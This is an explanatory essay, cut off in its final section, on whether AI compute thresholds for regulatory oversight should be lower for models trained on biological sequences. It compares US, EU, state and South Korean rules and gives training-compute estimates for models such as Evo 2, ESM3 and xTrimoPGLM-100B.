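# Should Compute Thresholds for AI Oversight Vary by Training Data Domain?

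## What does it mean to set a compute threshold by data domain?

Several AI laws place duties on a developer once the computing power used to train a model passes a fixed number, called a compute threshold. The duties range from notifying a regulator to testing the model for dangerous abilities. In the simplest design, the same threshold applies to every model, whatever its training data. A domain-specific threshold applies only to models trained on a particular kind of data, or data domain, such as computer code, chemical structures or DNA. Lawmakers may set it well below the general threshold if they think such models become dangerous with less compute, or above it if they think the opposite.

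Suppose one developer trains a model on text from the web, and it learns to answer questions, write software and summarize contracts. Another developer trains a model on genomes, and it can predict and write DNA but cannot produce a sentence of English. Each training run takes about 2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. US and EU rules have each treated such models differently, but in opposite directions. Under the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, the developer of the genome model would have had to report to the government, while the developer of the text model would not. In the EU, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act say that a web-text model trained with 10^24 operations is likely a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, and so is subject to documentation duties. A weather model trained with the same compute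 is not, because it generates neither language nor images or video from text. A model that writes only DNA would be excluded for the same reason. The disagreement comes partly from purpose, since the Commission was looking for breadth of use and the US order was meant to guard against weapons, but it also shows that equal compute is not enough to decide whether two models should be treated alike.

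### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Descriptions of chip speed often use the same letters to mean operations per second.

For the most common design of large language model, the dense transformer, developers estimate the total with a short formula:

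C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the small pieces into which developers cut the data). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

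The genome model in the example has a real counterpart. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model with 40 billion parameters and a little over 9 trillion training tokens, each token a single letter of DNA. Using the round figure of 9 trillion, the formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result is approximate because Evo 2 combines transformer operations with other kinds. A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 23,000 of these chips a week at half their peak speed, the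 rate the European Commission assumes in its worked examples. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. That margin could matter for a model close to a threshold, but it is small compared with the gaps between thresholds, which usually differ by factors of ten or more.

Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of data, very different models can have similar totals. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has four times as many parameters and a third as many tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula also has no term for the subject matter of the data. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, whether the token is a fragment of an English word or a letter of DNA. If subject matter affects how dangerous a model is, training compute does not measure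 that effect.

### Why regulators accept a proxy

Regulators care about the risk that a model will contribute to serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. Training compute is an easily measured proxy for that risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler point out that none of these correlations is perfect and call the proxy "very crude", although they favor using it.

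Their reasons are mostly practical, starting with timing. A developer plans the size of the model and the amount of data before committing thousands of chips to a run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, estimates that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while they are still useful. The measurement is also easy, since it needs only a few numbers that the developer has on file. It leaves little room for dispute, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total from its own billing records without seeing the model or the data.

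Capability evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, measure risk more directly but lack most of these advantages. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, they have no standard method, two competent evaluators may reach different results, and proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. They also take place after the developer has paid to train the model.

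A high compute threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in chip time and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. At the same prices, the two models in the example would cost around $1.5 million each, and a model of 10^23 FLOP only $70,000. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would reach many university laboratories. Setting a much lower threshold for one data domain would therefore give up part of this advantage.

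### Trigger or verdict

How good a proxy has to be depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Crossing it can start a closer review, or it can settle how the law will treat the model. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should be an "initial filter" and should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and proceed to a thorough assessment only if it does.

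The AI Act mostly follows this pattern. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models, but the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues conclude from this that classification by compute does not have to be perfect. A threshold used as a verdict leaves no such room for error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for an upper limit beyond which nobody could train or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions, and if that limit were wrong, the law would forbid something harmless.

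Any threshold based on a proxy produces two kinds of error: missed cases, which are dangerous models below the threshold, and false alarms, which are harmless models above it. Using the threshold to trigger an assessment makes false alarms less burdensome, because the developer of a harmless model pays for the assessment and then, if the law is well designed, faces no further requirements. It helps much less with missed cases, because a dangerous model below the threshold is not assessed unless the regulator has some other way of finding it. The level of the threshold therefore still matters even when crossing it has mild consequences.

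### One line for two domains

A hypothetical example shows the problem with a single threshold. Suppose that text models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and genome models at 10^23. Suppose also that developers have trained 150 text models, of which 100 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 40 took 3 × 10^24 and 10 took 3 × 10^25. They have also trained 15 genome models, with 10, 4 and 1 at the same three sizes. The 10 largest text models and all 15 genome models are dangerous, which makes 25 of the 165 models.

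| Threshold | Models above the line | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP for all | 165 | 0 | 140 |
| 10^24 FLOP for all | 55 | 10 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP for all | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^25 for text, 10^23 for genomes | 25 | 0 | 0 |

With the single threshold at 10^23, the regulator finds every dangerous model but also has to examine 140 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10^25 exempts all 140, but the regulator then misses 14 of the 15 dangerous genome models. At the middle setting, the regulator still examines some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

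Any single threshold between 10^23 and 10^25 will produce errors unless nobody trains models in that range. Genome models in the range but below the threshold are missed cases, and text models in the range but above it are false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more genome models, and lowering it does the reverse. A regulator limited to one threshold has to decide how many needless assessments are worth doing to catch one more dangerous model, and the answer will depend on how bad the harm could be.

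The split threshold classifies every model in the table correctly because, in this example, danger begins at an exact amount of compute in each domain, and everyone knows that amount and which domain each model belongs to. Real cases will be less clear-cut, so a split that works will reduce errors but not eliminate them.

### When a split helps

Separate thresholds help only if danger per FLOP differs between domains. If text and genome models became dangerous at the same level of compute, a second threshold would only add paperwork. The approach also depends on danger rising with compute within each domain, which Heim and Koessler treat as the key consideration for any domain-specific threshold. If data quality, for example, matters far more than compute, no compute threshold will separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Heim and Koessler add that even a correctly placed threshold may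 be unworkable if it is so low that a broad range of developers can exceed it.

The other condition is that the regulator can reliably identify a model's domain. In the invented example, if half of the 14 genome models below 10^25 FLOP are mistaken for text models, the split threshold misses 7 dangerous models. If all of them are, it misses 14 and performs no better than the single threshold of 10^25. Mistakes in the other direction also matter, because text models are so much more common. Misclassifying one in ten of the 140 harmless text models as genome models produces 14 false alarms.

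Identifying the models that a domain-specific threshold covers is hard because developers can mix data from different domains. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically sees around ten trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* observes that such a model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still be mostly a text model. A rule for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences would not apply to it. Lawmakers could set a lower percentage, but someone would then have to measure how much of the training data was biological. Compute is appealing as a measure largely because a cloud company can confirm how many operations a customer ran without looking at the data. It cannot confirm what the data contained in the same way, so a domain-specific threshold requires a kind of inspection that an ordinary compute threshold avoids.

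A regulator must also decide how broad each domain should be. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, from Evo 2's training data. Another developer could include those genomes and use the same amount of compute, and both models would count as biological sequence models. If the danger comes from training on those genomes, that label is too broad. A narrower label would fit the danger better but would require the regulator to know still more about the data.

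### The parallel with chemicals

Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The risk from a substance depends on both its hazard, the harm it can do, and exposure, how much of it reaches people. Both are slow and expensive to measure, so regulators use proxies. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure and requires more safety data from firms that make or import more of a substance each year. The threshold of toxicological concern uses molecular structure as a proxy for hazard and gives untested chemicals a daily exposure limit according to their structural class. Training compute is like tonnage, in that regulators can get it from a firm's records and use it as a proxy for capability. Data domain might be like structural class, a rough guide to what kind of harm is possible before anyone has run a test.

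## Which AI rules have treated kinds of training data differently?

The 2023 US executive order on AI and the US rule restricting American investment in Chinese technology both set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU uses a model's type of output to decide whether it counts as general-purpose, which leaves most biological sequence models outside the EU's rules. The newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all data domains.

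### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

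A company above either threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy) and how it secured them, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had already run on certain dangers, such as whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or could copy itself. Crossing a threshold had fairly mild consequences, because the reporting duty did not require a company to hold back a model.

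The figures of 10^26 and 10^23 were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce was then to update those conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had issued final conditions.

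The 10^23 threshold was low compared with what a large computing cluster could perform. The same section of the order also required owners of large clusters to report, and it set the threshold for them at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days.

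The biological threshold fitted poorly with the order's definitions. The order required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. A protein model with 5 billion parameters, trained only on amino acid sequences, would not meet most of that definition. Yet the interim conditions covered "any model" above the thresholds. The order seems to have applied a threshold for specialized models to a category meant for general ones, so the developer of a small protein model could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply.

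Biology was the only domain with its own compute threshold. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control, but the order set no lower threshold for any of these. It addressed hacking separately, telling Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers training models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold for these reports was 10^26, with a condition on cluster size, and models trained mainly on computer code received no special treatment.

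### Where 10^23 came from

The order does not explain either number. The White House chose them before it had an official assessment of the risk. The same order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and the Secretary of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, on how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks. Treasury officials later considered the order's thresholds "and related rationales" when writing their own rule, so some reasoning probably circulated inside the government, but they did not describe it.

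A plausible explanation is that the White House set each threshold near the training compute of the largest models then existing in its domain. Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological sequence models in January 2024 and plotted the training compute of 46 systems. It identified only one above 10^23 FLOP, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The formula in the previous section gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP for that model. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Leading companies were regularly using ten or a hundred times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B for other kinds of model, or roughly 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is just short of the general threshold.

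If that was the method, both numbers were set to cover models at or beyond the frontier at the time. A protein model at 10^23 and a text model at 10^26 might then be equally unusual without being equally dangerous.

Epoch AI's count also suggests that the biological threshold initially applied to almost nobody in the United States. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotechnology company, had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, and a US statutory reporting duty would probably not have applied to them. This was unlikely to last, because training compute for biological sequence models had been growing eightfold to tenfold a year, fast enough for successors of the models just below the threshold to pass it within about a year.

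The language model Galactica-120B exceeded 10^23 operations, and its training data included protein and genome databases. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold likely did not apply, because biological data was a minority of the total. Developers had made the code and weights of the vast majority of the biological models freely available. Requiring these developers to report who possesses the weights and how they are protected would achieve little, since anyone could download the weights.

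### A smaller gap in the investment rule

In November 2024, the Treasury Department used the same phrase, "primarily biological sequence data", in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule restricts American investment in certain chip, quantum computing and AI businesses connected to "countries of concern", in practice China. It prohibits covered investments in a business that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological. Below those levels, as the National Law Review reported, investors must notify the Treasury about systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold that is the same for every kind of data.

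The biological threshold is therefore a tenth of the general one, whereas in the executive order it was a thousandth. The lower threshold changes the outcome only for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, xTrimoPGLM-100B falls below that range, so an American could invest in the business developing it if no other prohibition applied, but would have to notify the Treasury.

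Treasury had asked for comments on several possible thresholds. A number of respondents wanted the general prohibition to start at 10^26, partly for consistency with the executive order. They disagreed about biology. One recommended the 10^24 that Treasury eventually adopted, and another preferred separate regulations on the use of biological sequence data. A third wanted only notification, arguing that the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive and that life sciences research relies heavily on open sharing. That respondent also thought notifications would help the government learn about these models. This objection to a prohibition is serious, because a false alarm would block a harmless investment.

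In its reply, Treasury listed factors it had considered but did not show how it arrived at 10^24. These included advice from government experts, the likely growth of computing power, and the number and national origin of existing models at each level from 10^23 to 10^26. Treasury noted that the chosen thresholds covered models from a country of concern, some of them biological, whose scale and capability had implications for national security. This suggests that Treasury, too, set its thresholds partly by looking at which models they would cover.

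The rule also has a prohibition that applies, regardless of compute, to AI systems that a developer designs exclusively, or intends, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Treasury clarified that the military category includes the design of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a protein model meant for that purpose is covered however small it is. This prohibition does not apply to a model whose developer has none of these purposes, even if someone else could use it to design a weapon, so the compute thresholds still matter for such models.

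### The European Union's two steps

The EU's AI Act has no special compute threshold for biology. A regulator must first decide whether a model is general-purpose and then whether it poses systemic risk.

Article 51 governs the second decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated law as of July 27, 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", whatever its training data. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

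Annex XIII lists the criteria for these designations, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, training compute and performance on benchmarks. Another criterion is modality, the kind of material a model takes in and produces. The Commission is to consider "state of the art thresholds" for each modality and the specific type of inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. The Act therefore already allows different standards for different kinds of data. But the annex sets no numbers for this criterion, and the criterion applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose.

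The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives no precise test for either. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that models with at least a billion parameters should qualify if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into an "indicative criterion" that a model's training used more than 10^23 FLOP and that it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. That is roughly the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation,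 but changed it after deciding that some of its example models, built by academic groups and non-profits purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

The Commission set the second condition because, in its view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. It counts computer code as text, so a model that writes only code meets the condition, but one that writes only DNA apparently does not. The condition concerns a model's output rather than its training data, but specialized models usually generate the same kind of data they were trained on.

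The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text but does only one narrow job, so the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. A model that does not meet the criterion can still qualify if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines determine how the Commission will act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, with fines if necessary.

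### A model that writes only proteins

ESM3, a family of protein models, is an example of how these conditions apply to biology. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the two larger ones are available only through the developer's online service, which has safety filters.

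Published accounts disagree about which version passes 10^23 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, with 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives a far lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

To reach 10^24 FLOP with the smallest version, the developer would have had to go through the data more than 150 times. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives 10^24 for the largest version instead. That is much more plausible, since a single pass through the same data with 98 billion parameters takes about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If Hopkins is right, the largest version is well above the Commission's compute figure and the smallest is at about a fifteenth of it. The compute condition would then exclude the version that anyone can download and include the one behind safety filters. The executive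 order's biological threshold, also 10^23, would have divided them the same way.

The language condition is an obstacle for all three. Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that ESM3 could meet it, because the guidelines do not expressly limit "language" to human language and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences much as a text model does words. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reason for choosing language. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the reference to speech suggests human language, and that ESM3 closely resembles the "physical systems" models that the Commission gives as examples outside the Act.

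Hopkins also proposes using the exception for models with significant generality. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures and annotate their functions, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough. This is the stronger argument because the Commission could accept it without stretching the meaning of "language". But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission expected to use the exception rarely, and a decision about one model would leave developers of other models uncertain. Hopkins therefore wants guidance for biological models as a group.

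Even if ESM3 qualified as general-purpose, it would not automatically face the duties for systemic risk. Its largest version is a factor of ten below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it. The Commission's FAQ describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it matters which models ESM3 is compared with. ESM3 can do very little compared with a leading language model, but Qureshi and colleagues regard it as a frontier model for protein design. Annex XIII refers to thresholds for each modality, which gives the Commission some basis for comparing ESM3 with other protein models instead.

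Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, and they would prefer that the Commission both designate the model and revise the guidelines. Even a protein-only model trained with 10^26 FLOP would fail the language condition, and its developer would have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models unless the Commission made an exception.

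### State laws and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *The AI Regulation Map*, Master of Something's guide to US AI laws, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The duties mostly concern publishing safety information and reporting incidents.

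New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with definitions and penalties markedly different from California's, then aligned it with California's law through an amendment signed in March 2026. The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely mirrors the other two. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

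None of these laws has a lower threshold for biological, chemical or any other data, but they do contain a less obvious data condition. SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which the law defines partly by whether they were trained on a broad data set and partly by how general their output is. A genome model could fail both tests, so its developer might have no duties under the law even if training used more than 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the regulated category as a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, so excluding a genome model would fit the category's purpose. SB 53 lists biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess, but this does not affect which models the law covers.

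For now, the condition on broad data makes little practical difference to biology. Evo 2, the genome model in the previous section, used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the threshold. Adding a lower threshold for biological models would also have a limited effect by itself, because the heavier duties depend on revenue, and a university laboratory or young biotechnology company is unlikely to have $500 million in annual revenue.

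Other states may adopt the same approach. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. However, the accounting firm KPMG warns in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that some of the state laws could be challenged or preempted under a federal executive order or the White House's national policy framework for AI.

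South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also imposes safety duties based on training compute. The government sets the threshold by decree, currently at 10^26 FLOP, and has no separate threshold for any data domain. The Act also has a category for "high-impact" AI, based on where people use a system, such as in health care or at nuclear facilities. A hospital's diagnostic tool can fall into this category even if it was trained with very little compute.

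### Federal bills that name dangerous fields

In April 2024 US Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. In December 2024 Romney and colleagues introduced a bill building on the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

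The framework covered fields beyond biology, but a specialized model in any listed field still had to exceed the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The list only ensured that models above the threshold were not exempt for being narrow, and no biological sequence model was close to that level. The framework also relied on the developer's intended use, which avoids measuring how much of a dataset is biological but requires the government to establish what the developer intended.

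The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. The bill defines these as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of data or field.

### The rules compared

The table gives the position as of December 2026. All numbers are total operations used in training.

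| Rule | Number | Condition on data, output or use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | Lower number for "primarily biological sequence data" | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Treasury rule, prohibition | 10^25; 10^24 for biology | Lower number for "primarily biological sequence data" | Final rule issued November 2024 |
| US Treasury rule, notification | 10^23 | None attached to the number | Final rule issued November 2024 |
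| EU guidelines, general-purpose status | 10^23 | Must generate language, or images or video from text; exceptions possible | Published July 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | General-purpose models only | In force |
| EU AI Act, designation under Annex XIII | None | General-purpose models only; biological sequences named as a factor | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Broad training data and general output | In force since January 2026 |
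| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Aligned with California | Enacted December 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Closely mirrors California | Enacted mid-2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, safety duties | 10^26 | No separate number for any data domain | In force since January 2026 |
| Romney and colleagues' federal framework | 10^26 | Broadly capable, or intended for one of four named fields | Related bill lapsed January 2025 |
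| Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill | 10^26 | None | Introduced September 2025 |

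## Does training compute predict danger equally well in every data domain?

A lower threshold for biology is justified only if biological models become dangerous with less compute than text models and their danger rises with compute. Good evidence shows that text models become more capable with more compute, although researchers disagree about how well this predicts harm. The evidence for biological models is more limited, and much of it suggests that training data matters more than compute.

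### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mostly on practical grounds, but they also make an argument about risk. With a given model design and training method, less compute produces a less capable model, so a developer who stays below the threshold to avoid regulation gets a weaker and probably safer model. Benchmark scores do not offer the same protection, because a developer might be able to lower a score without making the model much less capable. The argument relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error.

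Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the opposing case. Cohere develops AI models itself, and its policy primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led its research lab. Cohere argues that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the quantity measured, such as a baby's birth weight, has a clear relationship with harm, while compute has a much looser one. Developers can improve a model with little extra compute by removing duplicates from its data, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Cohere also lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

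These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare models by parameter count, not compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which is also critical of compute thresholds, lists the text model Gemma-7B at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the usual formula, a model the size of BLOOM would reach the same total after about 240 billion tokens, so a small model that beats a large one may have used as much compute. The winners in Cohere's examples are also newer and may have benefited from better algorithms. Heim and Koessler treat gradual algorithmic progress as a reason to revise thresholds, not to abandon them.

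Improvements made after the main training run are a more serious problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^26, with little change in its official total. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer, which would cover much of this range but not the top of it. They also note that some of these methods work better on larger models, so models with more compute may still rank as more capable even if absolute capability levels shift.

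Cohere's other main argument is that two equally capable models can carry different risks, depending on their training data, how people use them and what safety work the developer has done. Heim and Koessler accept this, which is why they want compute to decide only which models get a closer look. They complain that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about this function. The remaining disagreement is about whether this filter misses too many risky models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out that some of the largest models of 2024 were already capable enough for harmful uses, yet all of them were below the US threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler answer that the US threshold was aimed at models beyond the existing frontier, whose abilities would be hardest to predict. That purpose is reasonable, but it means 10^26 was not an estimate of where harm begins.

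An expert group convened by California's governor reached a similar position before the state passed SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises against using training compute alone and says it may work best as a first filter, if lawmakers use it at all. Public comments on the draft were divided over compute thresholds, but even supporters acknowledged significant flaws.

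One flaw Bommasani and colleagues list is that models for different modalities use vastly different amounts of compute. A single threshold will therefore cover many models in one field and none in another. But these differences do not show that danger begins at different levels of compute. A video model may need a lot of compute because video files are large, and a protein model may need little because there is less protein data. To justify separate thresholds, a regulator needs evidence about what models in each domain can do.

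### How much compute biological models use

Epoch AI divides biological models into two groups. Protein language models learn from raw sequences, much as a text model learns from text. Specialized models predict a particular property. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape into which a protein folds. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialized ones. AlphaFold 3 therefore probably used between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

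According to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, the largest version of ESM3 used roughly 25 times as much compute as its predecessor, ESM2. This supports Hopkins's figure of 10^24 FLOP for that version and implies about 4 × 10^22 FLOP for the largest ESM2 model. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the compute of a 150-million-parameter version of ESM2, and gets between 9 × 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. It also estimates 6 × 10^21 FLOP for ProtBERT, an older protein model.

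| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | Proteins | About 10^21 | 1/100 | 1/100,000 |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21 | 1/17 | 1/17,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protein structures and sequences | Probably 10^22 to 10^23 | 1/10 to 1 | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 |
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | Proteins | About 4 × 10^22 | 2/5 | 1/2,500 |
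| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 1/170 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | About 10^24 | 10 times | 1/100 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genomes | About 2 × 10^24 | 20 times | 1/50 |
| Gemma-7B, for comparison | Mostly text | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 times | 1/400 |

None of these biological models comes close to 10^26. A threshold of 10^23 would cover the few largest, but it would also cover Gemma-7B, a small text model that anyone can download.

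Estimates of the compute used to train biological models are rough. Epoch AI puts ProtBERT at 10^22 FLOP or more, nearly twice the figure in *ProtModernBERT*. Many biological models have no estimate, partly because their designs vary so much that no single formula covers them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found compute figures for only a small subset. These ranged from 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in about ten minutes at half its peak speed, to 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used in frontier training runs.

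Training compute has also grown more slowly than the eightfold to tenfold a year that Epoch AI reported in early 2024. When Epoch later analyzed the two groups separately, it found that compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the leading protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialized models. Both figures are uncertain because each comes from fewer than 20 models. At 3.7-fold a year, compute would take about three years to grow from Evo 2's total to 10^26.

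### Whether biological models improve with scale

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the capabilities of biological models rise enough with compute to make a threshold useful. They found little research on scaling laws for these models and thought data quality mattered much more for specialized tools than for general-purpose models. They were somewhat more open to a threshold for large models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, although research on those was also scarce.

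There is some evidence that scale helps. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2 on most benchmark tasks, and in 2024 Epoch AI concluded that protein language models had benefited greatly from more compute. Its 2026 survey, however, describes data availability and quality as a tighter constraint on progress than compute, and suggests that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse.

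ProteinGym, a benchmark that Notin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a more detailed picture for one ability. It collects laboratory measurements of how mutations change the way a protein works. A model ranks the same mutations from most to least harmful to the protein, and the benchmark compares the two rankings using a Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

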